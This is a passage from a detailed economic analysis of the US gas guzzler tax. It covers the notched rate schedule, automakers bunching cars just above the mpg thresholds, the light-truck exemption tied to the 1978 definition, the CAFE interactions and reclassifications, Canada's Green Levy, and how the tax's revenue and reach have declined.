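Later work on Japan found the same kind of behaviour under a different rule. Japan's fuel economy targets fall in steps as vehicle weight rises. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found that manufacturers responded by making vehicles heavier. An early draft reported that 10 percent of Japanese vehicles bunched at the weight steps, and put the harm from the added weight at $1,500 per affected vehicle, or $700 million a year. The steps in the American tax at least reward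 manufacturers for making cars that burn slightly less fuel.

### How much the tax pays for a saved gallon

The tax is meant to save fuel, so one can ask how much tax a company avoids for each gallon its improvement saves. Sallee assumes that a car travels 120,000 miles in its life, the figure that Congress used for a tax credit on hybrid cars. The fuel saved is then:

gallons saved = 120,000 ÷ old mpg − 120,000 ÷ new mpg

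With the current tax table, the results vary enormously:

| Improvement in tax rating | Gallons saved | Tax avoided | Tax avoided per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 to 22.5 mpg | 24 | $1,000 | $42 |
| 14.4 to 14.5 mpg | 57 | $900 | $16 |
| 21.5 to 22.5 mpg | 248 | $1,000 | $4 |
| 21.5 to 22.4 mpg | 224 | $0 | $0 |
| 22.5 to 30.0 mpg | 1,333 | $0 | $0 |

Raising a car's fuel economy from 21.5 to 22.4 mpg saves more than nine times as much fuel as raising it from 22.4 to 22.5 mpg, but only the smaller improvement reduces the tax. Improvements above the 22.5 mpg threshold bring no tax benefit, however large.

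Part of the variation comes from measuring fuel economy in miles per gallon. One extra mpg saves about 390 gallons over the life of a 17 mpg car but only about 130 for a 30 mpg car. A tax that gave the same incentive for every gallon saved would have to rise faster and faster as fuel economy fell. The notches add far more variation.

### What the notches cost

Some of the small changes that companies make to cross a notch cost more than the fuel savings are worth. Sallee and Slemrod tried to estimate this waste. They assumed that the tax is right on average and that each extra mpg is worth $800 to society, the same as their figure for the average step in the tax. They also assumed that companies have already made every improvement buyers would pay for, so they make late changes only because of the tax, and that these changes are too small to affect which car anyone buys.

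The uneven endings in the IRS list imply that automakers moved about 4 percent of the taxed models over a notch, by an average of 0.17 mpg. At $800 per mpg, that improvement is worth $134 a car. But crossing the notch saves the company $800 in tax, so it will accept any change that costs less than that. If the costs are spread evenly between zero and $800, the average change costs $400, and society loses about $266 on each altered car. Averaged over all cars in the taxed range, the loss is $10.50 a car.

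A smooth tax, under which every 0.1 mpg was worth $80, would lead companies to make only the cheap changes, and to make them on every car. Sallee and Slemrod estimate a gain of $2.70 a car from such a tax. The loss from the notches is about four times this gain. The ratio differs between versions of the study. Sallee, citing an earlier draft, gives three times, and Slemrod, citing the 2012 published version, gives five.

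The late changes are a net loss if an extra mpg is worth $800 to society, but they would be a net benefit if it were worth more than about $2,400. For a car going from 17 to 18 mpg, those values equal about $2 and $6 for each gallon saved.

The estimate also leaves out the notch at 22.5 mpg, where bunching is strongest, because the IRS list doesn't include cars that avoided the tax. Nor does it cover early design decisions about engines and bodies, where a tax on fuel economy could save the most fuel. The loss would be small, about $1 million for 100,000 taxed cars.

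### The case for steps

In the published version, Sallee and Slemrod conclude that notches are an inefficient substitute for smooth policies. In a later paper, Slemrod gives more weight to the arguments for notches. A short table may cost less to administer than a formula. People may also notice a jump more than a gradual slope, though Slemrod says there is little evidence on this. Notches also limit disputes. He compares them to letter grades, where only students near a boundary have a reason to complain, but they complain harder than they would about one mark out of a hundred.

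The economists Alan Blinder and Harvey Rosen argued in 1985 that notches can be useful. A subsidy for every unit of something, such as charitable giving, pays people largely for what they would have done anyway. A notch that gives a single payment for passing a set level can avoid much of that waste, and in their simulations it sometimes encouraged more of the activity for the same money. The level has to be one that people will make an effort to reach. Sallee and Slemrod doubt that most policies have notches for this reason, and the guzzler tax shows little sign of such planning, since its steps come at every mile per gallon from 12.5 to 22.5.

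Simplicity is a weak defence of the tax's steps, because EPA already rates cars to the nearest 0.1 mpg and a smooth formula would need no new measurements. If Congress had applied the per-gallon formula in Carter's 1977 draft to exact ratings, the tax at the draft's 1985 rate would have been about $10 higher for a car rated 22.4 mpg than for one rated 22.5.

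## The exemption for light trucks

An automaker can avoid the tax entirely by building a vehicle that the law classes as a light truck. The tax on a car rated at 18 mpg is $2,600, but a light truck with the same rating is exempt. Below 12.5 mpg, truck status saves $7,700, whereas improving a car's mileage enough to move one step in the tax table saves at most $1,300. Turning a car into a truck takes years of design work, far more than fitting a spoiler to gain 0.1 mpg, but the exemption then applies however much fuel the vehicle burns.

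### A boundary frozen in 1978

The exemption in the U.S. Code covers any vehicle that counts as a "nonpassenger automobile" under the Transportation Department's CAFE rules "in effect on the date of the enactment", which was 9 November 1978. Later changes to the CAFE definition therefore do not affect the tax. When Congress reorganised the transport laws in 1994, it updated the cross-reference in this clause but left the date unchanged. The boundary between taxable cars and exempt trucks has therefore been fixed for longer than either the 22.5 mpg threshold or the dollar amounts of the tax.

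The CAFE law defines trucks mostly by exclusion. As a Federal Register (2025) notice explains, a passenger automobile is one that the Secretary of Transportation decides is made mainly to carry ten people or fewer. The law excludes vehicles that have a significant feature for off-highway driving and either four-wheel drive or a gross vehicle weight rating above 6,000 pounds. Any automobile that is neither a passenger automobile nor a heavier work truck is a non-passenger automobile. The Secretary sets the details by regulation.

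The current regulation, eCFR's *Non-passenger automobile*, keeps the framework of the 1978 rules with some later additions. It gives a vehicle two ways to become a light truck. One is to do at least one of these jobs:

- carry more than ten people
- provide temporary living quarters
- carry property on an open bed
- give more room to cargo than to passengers
- make extra cargo room when the owner takes out or folds away the seats, leaving a flat floor

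The other is to be capable of off-highway driving. For that, a vehicle needs four-wheel drive or a gross vehicle weight rating above 6,000 pounds, and it must meet at least four of these five measurements:

- an approach angle of at least 28 degrees (the steepest slope the front can meet without scraping)
- a breakover angle of at least 14 degrees (which determines how sharp a ridge the vehicle can cross without touching its underside)
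- a departure angle of at least 20 degrees (the same as the approach angle, but at the rear)
- a running clearance of at least 20 centimetres
- a clearance of at least 18 centimetres under each axle

The seat test has changed the most. The older version covers seats that can be removed using the manufacturer's own fittings or simple tools such as screwdrivers and wrenches. CAFE used this version through model year 2011. The newer version requires three rows of seats, but the seats only need to fold or stow. A two-row vehicle can no longer qualify as a truck under CAFE through the seat test. The tax still uses the older version because that was the rule in 1978.

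The tax and the truck rules both use a limit of 6,000 pounds, but the tax applies it to unloaded weight and the truck rules apply it to gross weight. An SUV that weighs 4,800 pounds empty and 6,300 fully loaded is too light to be exempt from the tax based on its unloaded weight. However, it is heavy enough to qualify as an off-highway vehicle, even with two-wheel drive, if it has the required ground clearance and angles.

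Pickups qualify as light trucks because of their open beds, and minivans because their seats come out and leave a flat floor. Large SUVs usually qualify because they stand high off the ground and have enough weight, four-wheel drive or both. Crossovers, which are SUVs built like cars, can qualify with four-wheel drive and a body shaped to meet the required off-road angles. The Autopian, a car website, cites the off-road measurements as one reason so many crossovers have awkward front ends.

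Sallee describes light trucks as vehicles derived from trucks, which in practice means those built on a truck chassis with truck features. But none of the tests above concerns the chassis, so some vehicles that most people would call cars have qualified as light trucks. Sallee's examples include Subaru station wagons, the Chevrolet HHR and the Chrysler PT Cruiser, a small retro-styled hatchback.

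### The official reason, and how common trucks were

EPA says on its website that the tax leaves out trucks, minivans and SUVs because they "were not widely available in 1978" and people rarely used them for anything but business. This is fair for minivans, which did not become the standard family vehicle until the late 1980s, but doubtful for pickups, since the Trade Commission put light trucks at 23 percent of the market in 1977.

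Carter's draft would have taxed trucks, but the House chose a cargo test that exempted most of them, so Congress did not overlook them. The second half of EPA's explanation, that trucks were mostly for work, fits this history better than the first, since a cargo test is a sensible way to protect farmers and builders.

Sources differ on how common trucks were at the start. Sallee puts them at 10 percent of the personal vehicle market in 1978, while the Trade Commission's figure for about the same time is 23 percent. The two may have counted different things, since many pickups then belonged to businesses and might be left out of a count of personal vehicles. Sallee puts the truck share at roughly half by 2010, which is a fivefold rise from 10 percent but only about a doubling from 23 percent.

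Light trucks' share of the market has kept growing. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *美 'SUV 룰'이 바뀐다…현대차, 규제 완화 속 새 변수* that the Transportation Department now classes about 70 percent of new vehicles as light trucks and the rest as cars. On either starting figure, light trucks were a minority of the market when Congress exempted them.

Sallee divides the growth of light trucks up to 2010 into three waves. Minivans replaced station wagons and large sedans as the usual family car from the late 1980s. SUVs took buyers from more expensive sedans in the 1990s. Crossovers then took more of the sedan market, and almost all of them qualified as light trucks.

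### Where the thirsty cars went

Sallee tracked new vehicles rated between 20 and 22.5 mpg from the late 1970s to about 2010. The tax began to reach cars in this range in model year 1985. Over the period, passenger cars in the range almost disappeared, but light trucks in the range multiplied and replaced nearly all of them, so the range's share of the whole market hardly fell. Vehicles with low fuel economy should have become rarer across the market if automakers had met the tax only by improving their cars.

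Replacing a car with a light truck that has the same fuel economy rating saves no fuel. At 21 mpg, either vehicle burns about 5,710 gallons over 120,000 miles. Raising the car's rating to 22.5 mpg would save about 380 gallons over that distance. Either change lets the manufacturer avoid the $1,300 tax on the car.

Sallee also plotted each vehicle's fuel economy against its weight for the 1984 and 2004 fleets. The plots for cars alone show the gap described earlier, just below each year's threshold. When trucks are added, the 2004 gap at 22.5 mpg disappears, because trucks below that level were still selling in large numbers.

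Engineering improved a good deal between 1984 and 2004, and a 2004 vehicle went further on a gallon than a 1984 vehicle of the same weight. Automakers could have used this improvement to raise the fuel economy of heavy cars above the threshold, but the plots suggest that many customers who wanted a heavy vehicle bought an exempt one instead.

Few vehicles in the 1984 fleet fell below 19 mpg, even with trucks included. Sallee takes this as a sign that companies need several years to move vehicles from one class to the other and had not yet done so. That is plausible, but trucks have never owed the tax, so something else must have kept inefficient trucks scarce that year. The obvious candidates are CAFE and the high fuel prices that followed the second oil shock, both of which also affected cars.

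The comparison covers whole fleets rather than individual models or buyers. It shows that trucks took the place of cars, but it can't show that a particular family bought an SUV because the tax had removed the sedan they would have preferred.

### CAFE, the truck tariff, cheap fuel and taste

CAFE is the most serious rival explanation, because it also favours trucks and uses the same boundary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the Transportation Department that runs CAFE, proposed loosening the standards in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025). The proposal said that separate standards for cars and trucks had led manufacturers to almost stop making station wagons. A station wagon's extra mass lowered the car fleet's average fuel economy. A minivan or crossover did the same job but counted in the truck fleet, where the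 standard was easier to meet.

NHTSA was arguing for changes to the programme, so it had a reason to stress the harm CAFE had done, and its account doesn't discuss the guzzler tax. Still, the mechanism it describes is sound and affects many vehicles that the tax does not. A small crossover rated at 28 mpg would owe no guzzler tax as a car, so its maker gains nothing from the exemption. The maker does gain under CAFE if the crossover counts as a truck, because a 28 mpg vehicle can lower a car average but raise a truck average.

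That gain could be large for Hyundai, whose Tucson and Santa Fe SUVs make up about 40 percent of its American sales. 송 reports that NHTSA's latest projections raise Hyundai's required average from 34.9 mpg in model year 2029 to 38.5 in 2030, though the overall standards barely tighten that year. 송 attributes the increase to a new definition that moves some SUVs into the car class, but the figures come from a model of future sales and are not a fixed target.

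CAFE also complicates any claim that the tax saved fuel when American companies gave up large sedans. Sallee explains this with an imaginary automaker that barely meets its CAFE standard and sells a "Guzzler" and a "Hybrid". Suppose the standard is 27.5 mpg, the Guzzler gets 20 and the Hybrid gets 44. One of each gives a harmonic mean of exactly 27.5, so the company has to sell a Hybrid for every Guzzler. It would like to sell more Guzzlers, so it discounts Hybrids to keep its average at the standard.

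If a tax on the Guzzler cuts its sales by 10,000, the company can sell 10,000 fewer Hybrids and still average 27.5 mpg. It can therefore stop discounting Hybrids, and its average fuel economy doesn't change. Sallee thinks this happened less often than it might have, because European firms made most of the taxed cars and usually paid CAFE fines instead of meeting the standard. For those firms, a fall in guzzler sales would raise average fuel economy. The American firms that CAFE did constrain left the market for taxed sedans, but that doesn't prove the tax changed their fleets' average fuel economy.

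The tariff on imported trucks is a weaker explanation for the timing. The United States has charged 25 percent on them since 1964, about two decades before minivans and SUVs became popular in the 1980s, so the tariff alone cannot explain that change. It protected American companies' truck business and made it profitable, which gave them a good reason to promote trucks once buyers were interested. But it also made imported pickups more expensive, which would reduce trucks' share of the market, so the tariff better explains who built the trucks than why people bought so many.

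Cheap fuel and changing tastes explain more of the shift to SUVs. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, the year the threshold reached 22.5 mpg, and petrol stayed cheap for most of the next fifteen years. Buyers could afford heavier vehicles, and many liked the space and the high seats. SUVs later also became popular in Europe, where no guzzler tax pushed people towards them. But cheap fuel can't explain why low fuel economy survived in trucks and not in cars. If people had simply stopped caring about mileage, large sedans rated at 20 or 21 mpg should have come back too.

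The bunching at 22.5 mpg shows that the tax kept cars out of the taxed range. It is much less clear how many people who might have driven those cars chose trucks because of the tax.

Neither Sallee nor NHTSA estimates how much of the shift to trucks was due to the tax. Sallee names both the tax and CAFE as reasons to turn cars into trucks. Separating their effects would be difficult because both policies favour the same vehicles and began within a few years of each other. Comparing companies might help. According to Sallee, Asian automakers beat the CAFE standards comfortably, so truck status did little to help them comply. If they moved into SUVs as fast as their American competitors, that would suggest that consumer taste or the tax drove the move. Comparing models above and below 22.5 mpg could then help distinguish between those two causes.

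For now, the safest reading is that the exemption left a large gap in the tax's coverage and that the market shifted toward exempt vehicles for several reasons. Even if no company had designed a truck to avoid the tax, it would have lost much of its reach, because buyers who chose SUVs for other reasons were also buying exempt vehicles.

### Canada's tax on SUVs

Canada's 2007 tax, called the Green Levy, gives some idea of what a guzzler tax looks like when it exempts pickups but not SUVs and vans. It was laxer in other ways. It started at 13 litres per 100 kilometres, or about 18 mpg, so a car rated at 20 mpg paid in the United States and not in Canada. Sallee gives figures for both taxes:

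| | US gas guzzler tax (2006) | Canada's Green Levy (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| SUVs and vans | Exempt | Taxed |
| Pickups | Exempt | Exempt |
| Highest tax per vehicle | US$7,700 | C$4,000 |
| Share of models taxed | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| Share of sales taxed | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Revenue | US$208 million | C$64 million |

The Canadian levy reached nearly three times as large a share of sales as the American tax, even though its fuel economy threshold was lower. The ratio is only a rough guide to the exemption's effect, because people in the two countries buy different vehicles and the figures are two years apart. With the American threshold of 22.5 mpg, the levy would have reached more vehicles and the ratio would have been larger.

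Even so, 2 percent is a small share. Many of the taxed models sold in low numbers, according to Sallee, and the pickup exemption left out some of the least fuel-efficient popular vehicles. Because the levy covered SUVs, a Canadian company could not avoid it by replacing a large sedan with an equally inefficient SUV and would have had to persuade the buyer to take a pickup instead.

### The reclassifications of 2011 and 2026

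NHTSA has twice narrowed the truck class for CAFE. The first change, made in a March 2009 rule, applied from model year 2011. Companies had been counting many small two-wheel-drive SUVs as trucks along with the four-wheel-drive versions of the same models. Considered on its own, a two-wheel-drive SUV with a gross weight rating of 6,000 pounds or less cannot qualify as an off-highway vehicle, regardless of its ground clearance. NHTSA moved these SUVs into the car fleet unless they qualified as trucks another way.

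The second change is part of the CAFE rule that the department released on 28 September 2026, which also cut the standards themselves, as Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026) reported. NHTSA had proposed starting the new classification in model year 2028, but the final rule starts it in 2030, according to 송. Until then, an off-highway vehicle needs to meet only four of the five measurements. From 2030, it must meet all four on a shorter list. The Autopian reported that the proposal dropped axle clearance from the list and left the other values unchanged.

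The new test will exclude crossovers that qualify as trucks today despite failing one of the measurements it keeps. For example, a four-wheel-drive crossover with enough clearance but a long front overhang might have an approach angle of only 20 degrees. It can count as a truck now if it meets the other four measurements. From 2030 it will count as a car for CAFE purposes, unless it qualifies separately through its ability to carry and tow.

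The department expects the mix of about 30 percent cars and 70 percent trucks in the official statistics to reverse, which means reclassifying roughly 40 of every 100 new vehicles from trucks to cars. Song stresses that this is a change of category and does not mean that people will buy fewer SUVs.

Neither change alters who owes the guzzler tax. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) amends the department's current fuel economy regulations, but the tax depends on the November 1978 version. *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule* (Cuccio, 2026) describes the new rule as redefining the light truck. That is true for CAFE, but a crossover that met the 1978 tests will still be exempt from the tax in 2030.

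Government practice has followed the same line, but in one respect it is looser than the statute, which has no exemption for SUVs as such. The EPA page archived in January 2021, ten years after the first reclassification, still describes the tax as covering only passenger cars and excluding SUVs as a group. EPA's labelling rule in the eCFR likewise lists SUVs with pickups, vans and minivans as light trucks. But a low two-wheel-drive SUV with a gross weight under 6,000 pounds and seats that do not come out to leave a flat floor could fail all the 1978 tests, which would make it a taxable automobile.

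This gap probably matters little, because light two-wheel-drive SUVs tend to be among the more efficient SUVs, and any with a tax rating of 22.5 mpg or more would owe nothing. The frozen date matters more for heavy, powerful crossovers. Some of these may be reclassified as cars under CAFE in 2030 and have ratings low enough to be taxed. If Congress had tied the exemption to the truck rules as later amended, NHTSA's decision would have made them taxable without a vote in Congress.

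Under the same wording, a future NHTSA rule could also have exempted more vehicles from the tax by widening the truck class. The frozen date prevents both outcomes. Both rule changes narrowed the class, so the 1978 definition now exempts vehicles that the Transportation Department has decided, or will soon decide, to count as cars.

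## How far the tax's reach and weight have shrunk

In 2018 the gas guzzler tax raised $42.0 million, about a fifth of its 2006 revenue, and at most one new vehicle in 400 was subject to it. By then the average car had become much more efficient while the threshold stayed at 22.5 mpg, inflation had reduced the tax's real value, and buyers had moved to light trucks, which are exempt. For most of the tax's history, the truck exemption reduced its coverage the most. By 2017 the fixed threshold had become about as important, and inflation mattered least.

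### Revenue and coverage since 1980

Davis and Boundy (2022), in *Transportation Energy Data Book*, a reference work for the Department of Energy, give the tax's revenue for each year from IRS data. Selected years show the pattern:

| Year | Revenue | Revenue in 2018 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $0.7 million | $2.3 million |
| 1985 | $39.8 million | $92.9 million |
| 1986 | $147.7 million | $338.3 million |
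| 1990 | $103.2 million | $198.3 million |
| 1991 | $118.4 million | $218.3 million |
| 1998 | $47.7 million | $73.5 million |
| 2006 | $201.7 million | $251.2 million |
| 2008 | $172.4 million | $201.1 million |
| 2010 | $85.2 million | $98.1 million |
| 2014 | $48.2 million | $51.1 million |
| 2018 | $42.0 million | $42.0 million |

Their series ends in 2018, and the IRS's *SOI tax stats* continue it to 2025. Other sources differ slightly for some years. For 2006, Sallee gives $208 million and an earlier edition of the *Transportation Energy Data Book* (2012) gives $200.2 million.

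Revenue nearly quadrupled in 1986, when the last scheduled increase took effect. Adjusted for inflation, revenue was higher that year than in any other. It then gradually declined, and rose only 15 percent when Congress doubled every dollar amount of the tax in 1991.

Between 1998 and 2006 revenue quadrupled again, although neither the threshold nor the tax amounts changed. Companies must have been selling more taxed cars, or less efficient ones. The financial crisis does not fully explain the decline that followed. Sales of new cars and light trucks fell from 16.3 million in 2006 to 10.2 million in 2009, then recovered to 17.1 million in 2015. During that recovery, annual revenue from the tax fell from $99.3 million to $58.7 million.

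The tax has always covered a larger share of models than of sales. In 2006 it applied to 6.2 percent of the configurations that EPA rated separately but only 0.7 percent of vehicles sold. In 2008, according to Sallee and Slemrod, it applied to 77 of 1,248 configurations (distinct combinations of engine and transmission) and raised about $172 million.

Revenue also gives a rough estimate of how many cars were taxed in other years. The tax has been at least $1,000 per taxed car since 1991, so the $42.0 million collected in 2018 came from at most 42,000 cars, or 0.25 percent of the 16.9 million vehicles sold. The true number was probably lower. Sallee's figures for 2006 imply about 114,000 taxed cars and an average tax of about $1,800. At the same average, about 23,000 cars would have been taxed in 2018, or 0.14 percent of sales.

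A similar calculation for 1986, when the tax amounts were half as large, gives about 160,000 cars, or 1 percent of sales, with an upper limit of just under 2 percent. Even in its peak year, the tax applied to few of the vehicles Americans bought.

The tax is still in force. The IRS expects 385 responses on Form 6197, each taking an average of 7 hours and 41 minutes, according to a notice summarised in PolicyRisk's *IRS Seeks Feedback on Gas Guzzler Tax Paperwork Burden*. The number of responses is a poor guide to the number of cars, because one form may cover a manufacturer's sales for a whole quarter and another a single imported car.

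### The cars that still pay

Most taxed models are sports or luxury cars, according to the Vehicle Technologies Office's *FOTW #1183, April 26, 2021* (2021). Davis and Boundy's list for model year 2022 has 65 entries, including:

- supercars from Ferrari, Lamborghini, McLaren and Bugatti
- every Rolls-Royce on sale that year, and several Bentleys
- fast versions of ordinary luxury cars, such as the BMW M5 and the Audi S8
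- the Porsche 911 Turbo and GT3
- American performance cars, including versions of the Dodge Challenger, Chevrolet Camaro and Ford Mustang

Fourteen of the 65 entries are from American brands. Two versions of the Bugatti Chiron had a tax rating of 11 mpg and were taxed the maximum of $7,700. Sixteen entries had a rating that rounds to 22 mpg, which puts them in the $1,000 tax bracket.

The list also includes the Cullinan, which Rolls-Royce sells as an SUV. The government classed it as a midsize station wagon, so it owed the tax even though the EPA describes SUVs as exempt.

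Eleven years earlier, the tax had also applied to more conventional luxury cars. The 2012 edition of the *Transportation Energy Data Book* lists the BMW 750Li and the all-wheel-drive Mercedes S550 among the taxed cars of model year 2011, along with a Cadillac limousine and a Cadillac hearse. By 2022, the only BMW 7 Series on the list was the M760i, which has a twelve-cylinder engine.

### A fixed threshold and a rising average

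The CAFE averages show how far ordinary cars have moved from the threshold. They are based on the same two laboratory tests as the tax rating, so the two scales are nearly the same.

| Model year | Average car (mpg) | Threshold (mpg) | Threshold as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 80% |
| 1996 | 28.5 | 22.5 | 79% |
| 2006 | 30.1 | 22.5 | 75% |
| 2017 | about 39.4 | 22.5 | 57% |

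For the first twenty years, the fixed threshold remained almost as demanding because the average car's fuel economy barely improved. The CAFE standard for cars was 26 mpg in 1986, after the Transportation Department relaxed it, and 27.5 mpg from 1990 to 2010. It then rose quickly, reaching 38.5 mpg for domestic cars and 39.6 mpg for imports in 2017, and average fuel economy rose with it.

If the threshold had stayed at 80 percent of the average car's fuel economy, it would have been 24.0 mpg in 2006 and about 31.4 mpg in 2017. In 1986 a car could use up to 25 percent more fuel per mile than the average car without being taxed, and by 2017 it could use up to 75 percent more.

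The timing suggests that gains in fuel economy contributed a great deal to the recent fall in revenue. From 1986 to 2006, the average car gained about 2 mpg and revenue after inflation fell by 26 percent. The average car then gained more than 9 mpg from 2006 to 2017, and revenue after inflation fell by 83 percent from 2006 to 2018.

### What inflation did to the amounts

Congress never indexed the tax to inflation, and fixed excise taxes commonly lose value as prices rise. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *What Are Excise Taxes and How Do They Affect the Federal Budget?* gives the example of the federal gasoline tax, which has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993 and would be 40 cents if it had kept up with inflation.

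That comparison dates from about 2024. Combined with the price data in Davis and Boundy for 1991 to 1993, it implies that prices rose about 2.3-fold between 1991 and 2024:

| Tax | Amount since 1991 | Amount needed in 2024 to match 1991 | 2024 value in 1991 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $1,000 | about $2,300 | about $430 |
| Highest | $7,700 | about $17,800 | about $3,300 |

The 1991 increase more than offset earlier inflation. But prices doubled between 1986 and 2011, and since then the tax on a given car has been lower in real terms than it was before Congress doubled the amounts.

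Car prices have risen faster than prices in general, partly because buyers now choose larger and better-equipped vehicles. The average new car cost roughly $15,000 to $16,000 in 1991, and the average new vehicle cost about $50,000 in late 2025. The lowest tax fell from about 6.5 percent of the average price to 2 percent. It is an even smaller share of the price of most cars on the 2022 list.

Inflation explains little of the loss of revenue since 1986. At the per-car tax amounts in force since 1991, the cars taxed in 1986 would have brought in about $295 million. The tax raised $42 million in 2018, 86 percent less, because manufacturers sold fewer taxed cars and those cars were more fuel-efficient. If Congress had indexed the amounts to inflation from 1991, the cars taxed in 2018 would have owed about $77 million.

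Inflation has weakened the incentive to improve fuel economy, although it does not change which cars are taxed. In 1991, a company could avoid $1,000 in tax per car by reaching 22.5 mpg. The same improvement saves less than half as much today in real terms.

### What a moving threshold or a tax on trucks would have caught

The shift to trucks shrank the part of the market that the tax could apply to. The 2012 edition of the *Transportation Energy Data Book* puts light trucks at 24.7 percent of the market in 1985 and 42.8 percent in 2005. Davis and Boundy put them at 77 percent of sales in 2021, when Americans bought only 3.35 million new cars. The 2021 figure includes crossovers as trucks, while the earlier ones treat some two-wheel-drive SUVs as cars, so comparing them overstates the growth.

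It is possible to estimate how many vehicles the tax would have applied to if Congress had kept the threshold at 80 percent of the average car, or included light trucks, or both. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- **Classes.** Cars and light trucks follow the CAFE definitions. The separate and combined averages then imply that cars were 51 percent of new vehicles in 2006 and 52 percent in 2017.
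- **Spread.** Fuel use per mile follows a bell curve around the average for each class, with a standard deviation of 20 percent of that average.
- **Behaviour.** Companies and buyers do not react to the wider tax.

The 20 percent standard deviation is based on cars from the mid-2000s. About 1.4 percent of cars owed the tax in 2006, and Sallee and Slemrod estimated that the tax had pushed models with another 3.4 percent of the car market over the 22.5 mpg threshold. By that estimate, nearly 5 percent of cars would have been below the threshold without the tax. A bell curve centered on that year's average fuel economy has that share below 22.5 mpg if its standard deviation is about 20 percent.

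| Vehicles below the threshold, per 100 new vehicles | 2006 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Actually taxed | 0.7 | about 0.1 |
| Cars only, threshold at 80% of the average car | 5 | 5 |
| Light trucks only, threshold at 22.5 mpg | 25 | 4 |
| Cars and light trucks, threshold at 80% of the average car | 36 | 37 |

The tax applied to about 0.2 percent of cars in 2017. With a threshold of 31.4 mpg, it would have applied to about 10 percent of cars. If the existing threshold had covered light trucks, the tax would have applied to about 9 percent of them.

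In 2006, ending the exemption for light trucks would have added about five times as many vehicles to the tax as raising the threshold for cars. The average light truck that year got 22.5 mpg, exactly the threshold, so about half of all light trucks were below it, however widely their fuel economy varied.

By 2017 the average light truck had reached 28.6 mpg, and the two gaps were about the same size. The estimates for that year are rough because they depend on the assumed standard deviation. At 15 percent, each change would have extended the tax to about 2 in every 100 vehicles, and at 25 percent, to 7 or 8. The truck estimate may also be too low, because the class includes both efficient crossovers and large pickups, so its fuel economy doesn't follow a neat bell curve. The 2016 CAFE target for a large pickup was only 24.7 mpg, and versions with the biggest engines could easily have been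 below 22.5 mpg.

Together, the two changes would have made far more vehicles taxable in 2017 than the sum of their separate effects. The average truck would have fallen below a threshold based on the average car, so about two-thirds of light trucks would have owed tax. Congress might well have given trucks a lower threshold, as Carter's draft did, so 37 in 100 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

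Not all of those vehicles would have stayed on sale under a higher threshold. Companies would have improved some models and dropped others, as the tax is meant to make them do. In 1986, when the threshold was 80 percent of average fuel economy, the tax applied to only about 1 percent of new vehicles.

### Did the tax work, or did it stop mattering?

A tax can work even if it raises little revenue. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm they cause. Sallee's example is a tax on factories that leak toxic dye into rivers. A factory will stop the leak if that costs less than the tax, and otherwise it will pay. If stopping is cheap, almost every factory stops and the tax raises almost nothing.

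For a long time, the guzzler tax led carmakers to change their cars to avoid it. Models disappeared from just below each new threshold as it rose in the early 1980s, and from 1998 to 2007 they were still bunching just above 22.5 mpg. Carmakers paid no tax on the cars they changed in this way, so the revenue figures leave out the tax's main success.

Revenue rose after the 1991 increase, but makers and buyers were leaving the taxed range. Every amount doubled and revenue rose only 15 percent, so at the old amounts it would have fallen by 43 percent. Total vehicle sales fell by only 11 percent in that year's recession. By 1994 sales were well above their 1990 level, but the tax raised only $64.1 million, or about $32 million at the old amounts.

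Other factors were having the same effect on them, however. The budget act that doubled the guzzler tax also introduced a 10 percent luxury tax on the part of a car's price above $30,000, and many of the same models were subject to both. Buyers were also switching from expensive sedans to SUVs, which reduced revenue but did not necessarily save fuel.

The tax's revenue quadrupled between 1998 and 2006, so companies had not permanently given up making guzzlers, and any success the tax had in discouraging them probably did not last. Prices rose by about 24 percent over those years, which reduced the tax in real terms, and more of the cars people bought were subject to it.

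Revenue collapsed after 2006, more likely because of rising CAFE standards than because of the tax itself. The tax amounts were still losing value, and a weakening tax does not explain why companies left the taxed range faster than before. CAFE standards raised fuel economy across the whole car fleet, not just in models near 22.5 mpg.

The guzzler tax has also raised less than the fines for missing CAFE in the latest years of Davis and Boundy's tables. CAFE fines were $77.3 million for model year 2016 and $79.4 million for 2017, while the guzzler tax raised $72.5 million and $36.7 million. Davis and Boundy write that guzzler tax revenue "greatly exceeds" the fines, which is true of the whole period since the 1980s but not of these two years.

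The best evidence that companies still change cars to avoid the tax would be models bunching just above 22.5 mpg, but the bunching data described earlier stop in 2009, when the average car was much closer to the threshold. The 2022 list provides only limited evidence. Sixteen of its 65 entries were within about 1 mpg of the threshold, and their makers paid $1,000 a car instead of closing the gap. But the list leaves out any model improved enough to avoid the tax, so the tax may still have had some effect.

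On this evidence, the tax changed cars in its first 25 years but has probably done little since about 2010. It never had much effect on the market as a whole. Sallee makes a similar point about all American and Canadian taxes and subsidies of this kind up to 2010, which applied only to small groups of very efficient or very inefficient vehicles.

Research on hybrid subsidies shows that such policies can change what people buy. Sallee cites one study that found state subsidies raised hybrids' market share by about 20 percent, and another that attributed 26 percent of hybrid sales in Canada to provincial subsidies. Neither study measured the effect of the guzzler tax, and buyers of the taxed cars are mostly wealthier and may care less about $1,000.

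Even where the tax did improve a car's mileage, some of the fuel saving was lost because better mileage makes each mile cheaper, so people drive more. Sallee puts this "rebound effect" at about 10 percent of the fuel saved. With it, improving a car from 21 to 22.5 mpg would save about 340 gallons over 120,000 miles instead of 380. The tax also gives owners of old guzzlers no reason to replace them or drive less, whereas a gasoline tax applies to every car on the road.

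### When CAFE cancels the saving

The tax can also remove guzzlers from the road without improving the average new car, as Sallee's example of the Guzzler and the Hybrid showed.

The harmonic mean determines how many efficient cars a company must sell to offset each taxed one. Suppose the standard is 27.5 mpg, a taxed car gets 21 mpg and an efficient car gets 33 mpg. Over 120,000 miles, the taxed car burns 1,351 gallons more than a car exactly at the standard, and the efficient car burns 727 gallons less, so the company has to sell about 1.86 efficient cars for each taxed one.

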